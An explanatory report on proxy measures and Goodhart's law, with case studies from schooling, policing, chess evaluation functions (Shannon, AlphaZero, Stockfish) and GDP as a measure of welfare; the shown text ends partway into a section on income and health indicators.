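# Proxy measures in evaluation: why a single indicator misleads and how to protect what it leaves out

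## What a proxy is and why evaluators rely on one

A proxy is a quantity that people judge or pursue in place of something they care about more but find harder to measure. Education offices use test scores as a proxy for good schooling, walkers use step counts for health, governments use economic output for welfare, and universities use citation counts for good research. Most of these substitutions are sensible to begin with. They interest philosophers, economists and social scientists because people sometimes push the number up while the thing they wanted gets worse.

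A town that pays for a school wants children to leave able to read, do arithmetic and argue, to know some history and science, to get on with others, and perhaps still to like learning. Together these are the *target*, which is what the evaluator cares about. An *indicator* is any quantity someone measures for an evaluation, such as attendance, class size, spending per pupil, or the average mark in a yearly test of reading and mathematics. The average mark becomes a *proxy* when the education office ranks schools by it and treats the result as a ranking of how well they educate. History and the liking for learning are part of the target but are not counted in the mark, so they are *omitted features*. The philosopher Sven Neth calls these "unmentioned features" in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

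Whether a number is a proxy depends on how it is used. A teacher who gives the same test to find out which pupils cannot yet do fractions is using an indicator, and probably a good one for that purpose.

### Why people use proxies at all

The most obvious reason evaluators rely on a proxy is that they can't measure the target directly. Some of a school's effects on a child show only at age thirty, too late to help anyone choose a school now. Inspectors could discover other effects by sitting in classrooms for weeks, but no town would pay for that at every school every year. There may be no way to measure still others, such as whether a child will stay curious. Neth compares the loss from finding out what the target requires and pursuing it with the value people lose by pursuing the proxy instead. If the first loss is larger, the proxy is the better choice despite its flaws.

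Meanwhile, people still have to make decisions. Parents compare schools before the autumn, a ministry with money for one new building has to choose among three applicants, and taxpayers want head teachers to answer for results. A figure is useful in all these settings. People can compare two schools' averages without visiting either, and a head teacher who would dispute an inspector's impression for months has less to say against a calculation that anyone can check.

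Evaluators also rely on proxies for worse reasons. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, an update of a 1975 article), the management scholar Steven Kerr puts some of the blame on managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion. They look for simple, quantifiable standards and give too much weight to whatever is easy to see, such as a professor's publications rather than her teaching, or a basketball player's baskets rather than his passes. Kerr grants that simple standards may work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation, but a school is not highly predictable.

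### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies stand in different relations to the target, and Neth separates three.

A *subset proxy*, such as the reading-and-mathematics mark, covers some of the features that matter and ignores the rest. Neth concentrates on this kind because it arises naturally when evaluators cannot measure everything, so they count what they can.

A proxy may also include every feature that matters but weight them wrongly. In Neth's notation, the target might be αx + βy, where α and β express how much the features x and y matter, while the evaluator, who doesn't know these weights, uses x + y. Suppose only reading and music matter in a school, and reading matters twice as much. School A scores 80 in reading and 40 in music, and School B scores 60 and 65. Adding the scores puts B ahead by 125 to 120. Counting reading twice puts A ahead by 200 to 185, so the evaluator's unweighted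 sum ranks the schools in the wrong order even though it includes both subjects.

A *correlated proxy* need not contain any part of the target. Suppose an office judges schools by the number of applications per place. Nobody values applications for their own sake, but the office believes that parents apply to good schools. They often do, but a school that buys advertising will also draw more applicants without teaching any better.

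Many real measures combine more than one kind of proxy. A forty-word spelling test looks like a subset proxy because spelling is part of education, but it also relies on a correlation. Hardly anyone cares about those forty words in particular; they matter because a child who can spell them can usually spell thousands of others. A teacher can quickly break that correlation by handing out the list. Evaluators need to know which kind of fault a measure has because each needs a different remedy. Adding a history exam corrects an omission and better weights correct a badly weighted total, but neither helps if the word list has leaked. Neth's theorems deal mainly with subset proxies. He extends the central one to correlated proxies and does not address wrong weights.

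### Describing and steering

People use proxies for describing and for steering, and a flawed proxy does different harm in each case. *Describing* means using the number to form a belief. A family reads that a school's average mark is high, concludes that the school is good all round, and is wrong about the history teaching, which the mark doesn't capture. The family's false belief doesn't change the school. *Steering* means using the number to change something. The education office ties the head teacher's pay to the average mark, and the head moves two hours of teaching a week from history to mathematics.

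Nobody here has cheated, because mathematics is part of the target and the extra hours may well teach the children more of it. *Gaming* means raising an indicator by acts that do not serve the target, for example if the head encouraged weak pupils to stay at home on the day of the test. An honour code might prevent that, but it would do nothing about the lost history lessons.

The damage from steering by a proxy depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly choices, rewards or selection push the proxy upwards. Under light pressure, a flawed proxy can work well. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" when, near the starting point, whatever raises the proxy also raises the target. His example is a university department that counts publications as a sign of research success. At first, its members write more and research improves. But their time is limited, so they begin to give up significance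 and originality, which nobody counts, and eventually publish many variations on one paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. This is *proxy failure*, in which pushing the proxy further makes the target worse. Neth derives formal conditions under which it must eventually happen.

Although the two uses are easy to distinguish, they are hard to keep separate in practice. An office may publish school averages purely for information. Parents then use them to choose schools, head teachers start to worry about enrolment, and within a few years the averages influence how the schools are run, although nobody decided that they should.

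### The early statements

Several people noticed this within a few years of one another, each while considering a different subject. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz observed that when a task's goals are complex or subtle, the skilled people who carry it out can pursue their own ends at its expense. He did not formulate a law about measures, but his observation applies to them once somebody writes the task's goals down as metrics.

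In *Whither Now?* (1997), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the Bank of England asked him to estimate how much money people in Britain wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank credit. Within a couple of years the relation for £M3 had broken down, though the one for M1 held. Such relations were becoming unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

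Goodhart stated his law as a joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the familiar wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own 1997 version is stronger because it omits "tend to" and says that when a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". People now use a more general form, that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. In the rest of this report, *Goodhart's law* refers to this general form.

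The case behind Goodhart's law is less clear-cut than the law's fame suggests. Goodhart attributes much of the British breakdown to the change of regime. Banks that were newly free to compete for deposits offered such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. Steele makes the more general point that such regularities are real but depend on the institutions of the period that supplied the data. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, Goodhart adds that each country had tended to pick the measure with the steadiest record so far. A measure chosen for an unusually good record will often do worse afterwards by chance alone, so part of the pattern he saw may need no further explanation. In any case, he claimed little for it beyond "some limited empirical observation".

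Kerr, also in 1975, wrote that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. He also described the claims division of an insurance company, which tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This was a subset proxy that covered underpayment but not overpayment, because policyholders who received too little complained loudly, while those who received too much mostly kept quiet. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", and the staff overpaid claims.

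Boettger and Greer (1994) disagreed with Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can be wise to reward one and hope for the other. If they are right, the people who designed a reward scheme may have left a feature out on purpose.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with how governments evaluate their social programmes, and he published versions of what is called *Campbell's law* from 1969 onward. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

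Campbell's police example, taken from Jerome Skolnick's 1966 work, shows how pressure on an indicator can corrupt both the number and the work it is meant to measure. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the rate misleading. They could also reward a burglar caught in the act for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This corrupted justice as well, because burglars who confessed to more crimes got lighter sentences, and Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false.

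Campbell also described a case in Texarkana, where private contractors taught undereducated children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that tests may well be valuable indicators where teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of teaching. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and claimed his laws "at least for the U.S. scene", but he suspected that the problem was universal. Writers on Soviet industry had described the same problem in nail factories, which made their largest nails when judged by weight and their smallest when judged by the number of items.

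The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in her paper on the spread of audit in British universities and restates Keith Hoskin, who had made much the same point in a book chapter the year before. Strathern uses "target" to mean a figure that people must reach. In the vocabulary above, that is a proxy under optimisation pressure, not the thing the evaluator cares about.

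Strathern's example was the upper second, or 2.1, the degree class that British students increasingly expected to get. The more students expect a 2.1, the less it distinguishes between them. This loss of information is not in itself proxy failure, since the students may be taught as well as before, or even better. Goodhart's law and Strathern's sentence are about what happens to the measure. Harm to the target is a separate claim, found in the second half of Campbell's law, and it needs its own evidence.

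### Four responses

People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some would build a better single number by adding the missing features and correcting the weights. Others would track several indicators side by side and set a *floor* for each important feature, a minimum level that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere. Another proposal is to limit how hard anyone pursues an indicator, because modest pressure often helps where relentless pressure does harm. And some would put judgement above indicators, partly because people who work with a measure for long enough start to treat it as the thing it measures, a mistake known as *surrogation*.

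## Chess: counting pieces and what the count misses

Chess is a good example of how a proxy fails and how people have repaired it, because the target is simple and a reader can check each step by hand. The target is to win by *checkmate*, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. The usual proxy is the *material count*. A player values each piece in pawns (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, knight 3, pawn 1), adds up each side and subtracts. If White has a queen and a knight against Black's rook and two pawns, the totals are 12 and 7, so White's count is +5. The count leaves out the kings because both stay on the board until the game ends.

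In chess, material (the pieces and pawns a side has) is a correlated proxy for winning in Neth's sense. It is useful because the side with more material tends to win, but it omits features such as king safety, how freely the pieces can move, and how the pawns are arranged.

### Why the count works

The side with more pieces can usually bring more attackers to some square than the other side can bring defenders. The advantage also lasts, because a player who is a rook ahead can offer even exchanges until the extra rook dominates an almost empty board, and an extra pawn can become a queen if it reaches the far edge.

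Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, note that material is among the first things beginners learn. They also checked the conventional values against results. AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, and they took 10,000 of its fast games, at one second a move. They then fitted a formula that predicts the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) from piece counts alone:

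predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

Each word stands for the player's count of that piece minus the opponent's, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They chose the weights that minimized the average squared error, then divided them all by the pawn's weight. This gave values of 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen.

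So 3, 3, 5 and 9 are about the right weights for someone who looks only at piece counts. The agreement doesn't show how often that person would name the right winner. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating their values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games tend to be longer than human games and don't cover the full variety of human play.

The values also depend on the rules, because they summarise what tends to happen in games played under them. When the same researchers let pawns step sideways as well as forwards, the queen's value fell to 5.92 pawns and the knight's to 1.8, because the pawn, the unit of measurement, had become stronger. Steele similarly said that monetary regularities depend on the institutions of their period.

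### Shannon's evaluation function

A chess program needs an *evaluation function*, a rule for turning a position into a number. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave an example that amounts to this:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

P is the position, and each small letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i are for three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file, or column), backward (left behind its neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either adjacent file). The letter m is for mobility, which Shannon suggests measuring by the number of legal moves. The king's 200 points are an artificial way of including checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms together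 would do. The dots stand for terms he left out.

Shannon didn't think anyone would find a simple and exact function for chess, "because of the arbitrary and complicated nature of the rules of the game". Some games do have one, such as Nim, where players take matches from piles. A player can tell who can force a win by writing the size of each pile in binary and checking whether every column contains an even number of ones. Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play, but the only general way to find out which is to follow all the continuations to the end. Assuming about thirty legal moves at each turn and forty moves a side, Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ continuations from the starting position. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

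An exact evaluation function would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon's function takes many values, which he thought suited players who make mistakes, because being a queen ahead is an easy win while being a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one. He gave the piece values on the condition of "other things being equal", which he stressed with an exclamation mark.

### A mate that the count rejects

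In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the count is +5.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  r  .  k
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  p  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  N
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  Q  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
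2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White plays 1.Qg8+, putting the queen next to the black king. The king can't take it, because the knight guards that square. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with the rook, 1...Rxg8. White has lost nine points and captured nothing in return, so the count is −4. White then plays 2.Nf7, which is checkmate even though the count is still −4. The knight attacks the king, no black piece can capture the knight, and Black's own rook and pawns occupy every square the king could move to.

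Suppose a program chooses White's move by looking a fixed number of *half-moves* (single turns by one player) ahead and counting the pieces. It assumes that on each turn White will pick the move that leads to the highest count, and Black the move that leads to the lowest.

If the program looks one half-move ahead, it has no preference. White can't capture anything, so every move leaves the count at +5.

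At a depth of two half-moves, the program includes Black's reply, so 1.Qg8+ Rxg8 scores −4. If White retreats the knight to g4, Black can't capture anything and the count stays at +5. The program therefore plays 1.Ng4 or another safe move. It gives the mating move the lowest score of any move, the same as leaving the queen where the rook can take it for free.

At three half-moves the search reaches 2.Nf7, but a program that only counts pieces would still get −4 and reject the line. It finds the mate only if it also checks whether Black has a legal move left and ranks checkmate, the target itself, above any count.

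White would still be far ahead after 1.Ng4, so the error only delays the win here. It would lose the game if the mate were White's only chance.

### Looking further ahead

The obvious fix is to search deeper, but looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by roughly a thousand. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than sixteen minutes per move even at a microsecond each. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Masters know hundreds or thousands of standard patterns, and Shannon's examples include the mate above, which players call Philidor's Legacy.

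A chess program doesn't account for moves beyond the point where its search stops, and programmers call the resulting errors the *horizon effect*. In Shannon's example, an exchange of queens, White captures Black's queen. If the search stops there, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black will recapture on the next half-move. A program that looks for the highest count will favor lines that stop at such moments, because the count most overstates its advantage there.

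The horizon can also make a program lose pieces needlessly. Suppose White's bishop is trapped and Black is about to capture it. A program that searches three half-moves ahead may find a pawn move that attacks Black's queen. Black has to deal with the threat, White makes one more move, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. The program counts the bishop as saved, but the pawn move has only delayed the capture past the end of the search, and White may now lose the pawn as well.

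Shannon's answer was to apply the function only in "quiescent" positions, where no exchange or attack is under way. His test marked a position as unsettled if, for example, a piece was attacked by one of lower value. The program would search at least two moves deep and continue until the position settled, up to a limit of about ten moves. Programmers now call this kind of extension a *quiescence search*.

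After 1...Rxg8 in the worked position, the white knight attacks the more valuable rook, so the test correctly indicates that the program should look further. To save time, however, a programmer may let the extended search follow only captures. The search then continues 2.Nxg8 Kxg8, which leaves White with only a king against Black's king and two pawns, a count of −2. This is better than −4 but much worse than +5, so the program still rejects the queen sacrifice. It misses the mate because the mating move is not a capture. The program must also follow checks, as Shannon recommended, which takes little computation because a check allows few replies.

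A later study shows how much a good search can compensate for a poor evaluation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the evaluation score of Stockfish 8, a version of a leading free chess program, from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. Among the worst mismatches, there were twelve where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen, and the disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function did not need to account for the possible capture, because the program searched deeper during exchanges and corrected the score before choosing a move.

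### Adding what the count leaves out

Another repair is to add the omitted features to the function. Shannon's appendix lists candidates for the middle game: control of the centre, passed pawns (which no enemy pawn can stop), rooks on open files, well-placed knights, pins, and attacks on squares next to the king. He deliberately left out the more violent tactics because he thought a program could handle them better by examining particular lines of play.

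The worked position supports Shannon's point. At the start White has 32 legal moves, and Black would have 16 if it were Black's turn. Neither side has weak pawns of Shannon's three kinds, so the terms he wrote out give 5 + 0.1 × (32 − 16), or +6.6. After 1.Qg8+ Rxg8 each side has nine legal moves, and the function gives −4, the same as the plain count. Measuring more features of the position doesn't help here, because White's advantage lies in one particular move rather than in any general feature that the function measures.

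Extra terms help more with slow advantages, which may take twenty moves to matter, further ahead than a program can feasibly search. But each term needs a weight. In Shannon's function, ten additional legal moves are worth one pawn in every position, whether or not those moves are useful. He called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and said that programmers should set the weights by experiment. His function is a composite index and has the weakness of any fixed weighting, which is that a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. The exception is the king, which is worth 200 points, more than any gain elsewhere can offset.

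Programmers followed Shannon's plan for decades, and lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) still describe modern programs as following it. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) reproduces the hand-written function that Stockfish formerly used to evaluate middlegame positions. The function starts with piece values, adds a bonus or penalty for each piece's square, and then accounts for material imbalances, pawns, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and king safety. Cafiero notes that much depends on the coefficients.

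### Learning the evaluation from results

Shannon considered letting a program adjust its own coefficients based on its wins and losses, but the methods he knew of did not seem practical. AlphaZero does something close to this on a vastly larger scale, without anyone supplying the terms. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The network begins with random settings. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search, and stores the games. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the results of the stored games and its move probabilities closer to the moves that the search ranked highest. The improved network plays somewhat better games, which gradually replace the older ones. In the version that McGrath and colleagues examined,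 training ran for a million steps.

The program learned from results alone, and nobody told it what the pieces are worth. To test whether it had worked this out, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the network's estimates at successive stages of training. When the formula used only differences in piece counts, its weights settled near the conventional values that beginners use after about 128,000 training steps. They also fitted a formula with broader concepts taken from Stockfish 8. In that formula, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became useful predictors only at about 32,000 steps and later.

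Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, reached a similar view before he saw any of these measurements, by studying 100 games from each of several matches between earlier and later versions of the network. The version from step 16,000 had only a crude sense of material and lost pieces in exchanges. The version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material but seemed to underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version from step 64,000. In 1,000 games from sharp openings, the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 82.3 per cent of the time and lost 4.1 per cent. A better understanding of sacrifices can't explain the whole margin, because Kramnik thought the later version somewhat stronger in every respect. The fitted formulas also show only which human concepts correlate with the network's estimates, not how it computes them.

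Stockfish's developers added a neural network evaluation on 6 August 2020, at first alongside the hand-written function, and reported that version 12 was much stronger than any earlier one. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, a change that same month made the program use the network only where material was fairly even and the hand-written function elsewhere. This made the program up to 10 per cent faster and added about 20 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. The faster hand-written function was apparently good enough when one side was far ahead.

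Stockfish dropped the hand-written function from its released program in version 16.1, which came out in February 2024 according to *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), a copy of the announcement. The wiki dates the removal to version 16, from 2023, but Stockfish's release note says that 16.1 "marks the removal" and describes the new evaluation as fully neural.

From version 15.1, Stockfish's developers also changed what the score means, tying an evaluation of +1 to the likelihood of winning instead of the value of one pawn. *PAWN* (2026) estimated piece values by removing pieces from positions and measuring how Stockfish's evaluation changed. The knight came to 3.29 pawns and the bishop to 3.54, but the rook to only 3.77 and the queen to only 5.14. The researchers suspect that the rook and queen came out so low because of the new scale. A player who has already lost a bishop is probably losing, so a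 further loss can't lower the chance of winning by much. Tomašev and colleagues had allowed for this effect by using tanh in their formula, which may be why their queen kept its usual value.

### A result that everyone can see

Even a learned evaluation is a proxy. Stockfish's developers trained the network in Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Lc0, another neural chess program, rather than directly on wins and losses. They can keep the proxy tied to winning games by testing each new version against the old one. Version 16.1 won more than twice as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor, and people could accept that as an improvement without agreeing on what good chess is.

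Shannon chose chess partly because its goal is "sharply defined", and the later repairs depend on that clear goal. Tomašev and colleagues could fit piece values because every game in their sample had a result. If a coefficient in an evaluation function is wrong, the program loses games, which a programmer can see within hours and then play ten thousand more games to test a new one.

The education office in the previous section can't check its measure against wins and losses, because schooling has no final position that everyone recognises as a win. The office can't rerun a school year with different teaching, and parents who saw every outcome might still disagree about which school had done best. Researchers can sometimes check a proxy against later outcomes, but slowly and only in part. The office can copy Shannon by adding terms for history, music and attendance to its average mark, but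 it will have to choose the coefficients without games to test them.

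## Economic output: what GDP measures and what it leaves out

Statisticians add up an economy's haircuts, bridges and barley by weighting each at the price buyers pay, so they don't have to invent weights as the education office does. The total is *gross domestic product*, or GDP, the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a year or a quarter. "Final" means that the total includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker used, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour.

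Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, an essay on the measure's origins, gives the formula for calculating it from spending:

GDP = consumption + private investment + public expenditure + (exports − imports) + change in inventories

Consumption is what households buy, and investment is spending on things like machines and new buildings. Public expenditure covers services such as schooling but not pensions, which only move money from one person to another. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms include foreign goods. The last term covers goods that firms have made but not yet sold.

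### What the total includes

GDP uses prices to add unlike things together, but a price depends on what buyers can afford as well as on what they need. A watch that sells for 10,000 crowns adds as much to GDP as a thousand courses of antibiotics at ten crowns each, so GDP weights goods poorly when it is used as a proxy for well-being. Most things without a price add nothing. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, gives the example of free digital services that people now use every day. Statisticians do count free government services, but they generally value them at cost, so a school that teaches better on the same budget adds nothing extra to GDP.

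The *production boundary* separates activities that count as production, such as cooking in a restaurant, from those that don't, such as cooking for one's family. The line doesn't quite follow the market, because today's accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they were their own tenants. The economist Simon Kuznets left this rent out of the first official American estimates, and put it at about $2.7 billion for 1930, nearly 4 per cent of that year's national income.

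Unpaid work at home is much larger. Benjamin Bridgman of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis multiplied the hours that people report spending on cooking, cleaning, child care and similar tasks by the wage of paid domestic workers. He estimated its value at about 37 per cent of GDP in 1965 and 23 per cent in 2014, as reported in Conversable Economist's *What's the Value of US Household Production?* (2017). The share fell largely because women moved into paid jobs. A total that included household work would therefore have grown more slowly than GDP, by about 0.2 percentage points a year on these figures.

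"Gross" means that GDP is calculated without subtracting the machines and buildings that wore out during the year, or the oil and timber that producers used up. A country that spends heavily to replace worn-out equipment can have the same GDP as one that adds to its stock of equipment.

Finally, GDP leaves out how income is distributed. It is a total, and dividing it by the population gives an average, which rises by the same amount whether a given increase in income is spread across everyone or goes to one person.

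### A small economy over two years

Imagine a valley with 100 inhabitants, where prices don't change. In the first year, people look after their own elderly parents. In the second year, they pay their neighbours to do it and earn a wage looking after their neighbours' parents. The hours and quality of care stay the same. That year, a landowner also fells an old forest that nobody planted and sells the timber abroad for 200,000 crowns. The loggers work in what used to be their free time and receive 50,000 crowns. The other 150,000 is what the trees were worth standing. The table is in thousands of crowns.

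| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Part of GDP? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Household spending on goods | 800 | 800 | yes |
| Household spending on care | 0 | 150 | yes |
| Investment | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Public expenditure | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Exports minus imports | 0 | 200 | yes |
| **GDP** | **1,000** | **1,350** | |
| Wear on machines and buildings | 60 | 60 | not subtracted |
| Standing timber used up | 0 | 150 | not subtracted |
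| Unpaid care, at carers' wages | 150 | 0 | no |

GDP rises by 35 per cent. The 150 for care is work that people were already doing, which now falls inside the production boundary. In a real country the change might bring real gains, such as better-trained carers or an income of their own for women, but GDP would rise by the same 150 without them.

GDP includes the 200 from the timber but doesn't subtract anything for the lost trees. Next year the valley will have no forest to sell, so GDP will drop back to 1,150 if nothing else changes. The forest may also have held back floods and given people somewhere to walk. Nobody paid for either, so losing them doesn't change any line in the table.

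GDP per head rises from 10,000 to 13,500 crowns, but all the new money goes to the landowner and the loggers. The care payments cancel out, and everyone else can buy the same amount as before.

If the valley's statistician adds the unpaid care to Year 1 and subtracts wear and lost timber in both years, the totals are 1,090 and 1,140, a rise of less than 5 per cent. All of that rise comes from the loggers' work, and the totals still leave out the free time they gave up.

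### How a measure of activity came to stand for progress

In 1932 the US Senate asked for estimates of national income for 1929 to 1931. Economic planners had lacked data in the First World War, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). According to the same history, Senator Robert La Follette, who was behind the request, wanted more federal spending to end the Depression and needed to know where it should go. The Commerce Department brought in Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute. The department sent its report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), to the Senate with a covering letter dated 3 January 1934. The acknowledgments list Kuznets as responsible for the text.

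Kuznets (1934) measured national income rather than GDP in *National Income, 1929-1932*, a summary published in June 1934. He defined national income as a net product, after subtracting the materials and equipment used up in making it. It fell from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932, or by 53 per cent. Part of this was due to falling prices, and he thought the drop at constant prices was between 30 and 40 per cent. He also showed that losses differed by type of income. In the basic industries where he could separate wages from salaries, total wages fell by 60 per cent and total salaries by 41 per cent. Income from property across the economy fell by only 30 per cent.

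In the best-known sentence of the Senate report, on page 7, Kuznets warns that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He gives his reasons in the surrounding pages, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics quotes at length. People like to sum up complicated situations, and a definite number makes what it measures look simpler and more precise than it is. Opposing social groups fight over national income, which gives them a motive to oversimplify. Readers then read their own idea of welfare into the figure without checking the estimator's definition, a mistake close to what later writers call surrogation. Kuznets objected, for example, to the inference that a country with twice the income of another is twice "as well off".

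He also acknowledged leaving out the unpaid work of housewives and other family members. He had no reliable basis for valuing it, but he considered the omission large enough to distort the results. He noted that during the Depression the market economy had shrunk while families did more for themselves. This is the reverse of what happens in the valley, and it would make measured output fall by more than total production, paid and unpaid.

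Kuznets wanted a measure of welfare. In a 1937 passage quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, he proposed subtracting everything that a more enlightened society would regard as a "dis-service", including all spending on armaments. The same article quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why he lost: "Welfare was a peacetime luxury." The president would soon need a figure for the country's total capacity to produce, and a measure that subtracted military spending could not provide it. Kuznets himself used national income accounts during the war to set production targets for both the military and civilian sectors, according to *Simon S. Kuznets*, a memoir by his fellow economist Fogel.

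After the war, governments still wanted to know how much they could produce. The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP* says that Kuznets tried to shift attention from output to income and its distribution, but that the Cold War created a need for estimates of the Western powers' productive capacity. The accounts also spread with American aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan. According to van de Ven (2022), common definitions agreed by a League of Nations committee were adopted in 1947, and the first worldwide System of National Accounts (SNA) followed in 1953. Communist countries used a rival total, net material product, which left out most services, so a teacher's salary could count as production under the SNA but not in their accounts.

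A common standard made it easy to use GDP for new purposes without anyone having to decide that output was the same as welfare. International organisations group countries by GDP, investors judge prospects by it, and newspapers use its growth as shorthand for how a country is doing. Some uses also steer decisions directly. EU Reporter notes that the European Union uses the national accounts to set members' budget contributions and allocate its structural funds.

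In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi said that it was time to shift the emphasis "from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being", and to put well-being in a context of sustainability. It argued that production is a poor guide to how people live now, as with the care in the valley, and that even a good measure of present well-being wouldn't show whether it can last, as with the forest. A country could fix one problem and still have the other. The UN expert group repeated much of this diagnosis in 2026, but Stiglitz was a member of that group too, so this isn't independent confirmation.

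### The defence of GDP

Defenders of GDP usually begin by agreeing with Kuznets that it was never meant to measure welfare, and they conclude that it can't have failed to do so. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly described GDP in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) as a narrow measure of output that had acquired an importance its architects never intended. In this report's terms, GDP is a sound indicator of economic activity that others turned into a proxy for welfare.

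GDP was designed to measure productive capacity rather than welfare, which is a good reply to anyone who calls it badly made, although Kuznets had wanted a measure closer to welfare and governments chose capacity instead. But this defence is no use against a finance ministry that already treats growth as its overriding aim.

GDP is hard to replace for its original purpose. Suppose output falls by £100 billion in a recession, and every extra pound of public spending eventually raises output by £2.50. To recover the whole loss, the government needs to spend £40 billion more. Policy Research in Macroeconomics uses this example to show that a government needs the spending accounts as well as a warning of recession, because it has to work out how large its response should be. It also needs the accounts quickly, and American statisticians publish a first estimate about a month after each quarter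 ends. Because most countries follow the same manual, economists can also compare a recession in Chile with one in Poland.

The strongest argument for GDP is that growth has helped pay for things GDP leaves out. Even the UN expert group, which wants governments to look beyond GDP, accepts that rising output has allowed them to invest in health systems, schools and infrastructure, and that growth has indirectly contributed to longer lives, lower infant mortality and more education. If this is right, GDP is a reasonable correlated proxy for some of these things, at least in poor countries, which need more money to staff clinics.

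The World Economic Forum's *GDP isn't dead as a measure of well-being just yet* (2018) advises against discarding GDP. It uses a broader welfare index that includes consumption, life expectancy and inequality, and finds that consumption explains most of the difference in welfare between countries at different income levels. Some of the agreement between the index and GDP is built in, because consumption is the main component of the index and also a large part of GDP. The article also reports that welfare grew faster than income during the global financial crisis, especially in the hardest-hit countries of Western Europe and North America. GDP may therefore separate rich countries from poor ones well but still be a weak guide to whether life in one country is improving over a few years.

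### Income, health and biodiversity

The UN expert group's May 2026 report, which proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, includes a pair of charts showing GDP per head and healthy life expectancy. In Northern America, median GDP per head rose 24 per cent, from $43,143 to $53,659. Median healthy life expectancy at birth, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, rose from 66.9 years to 68.3 and then fell to 66.8.

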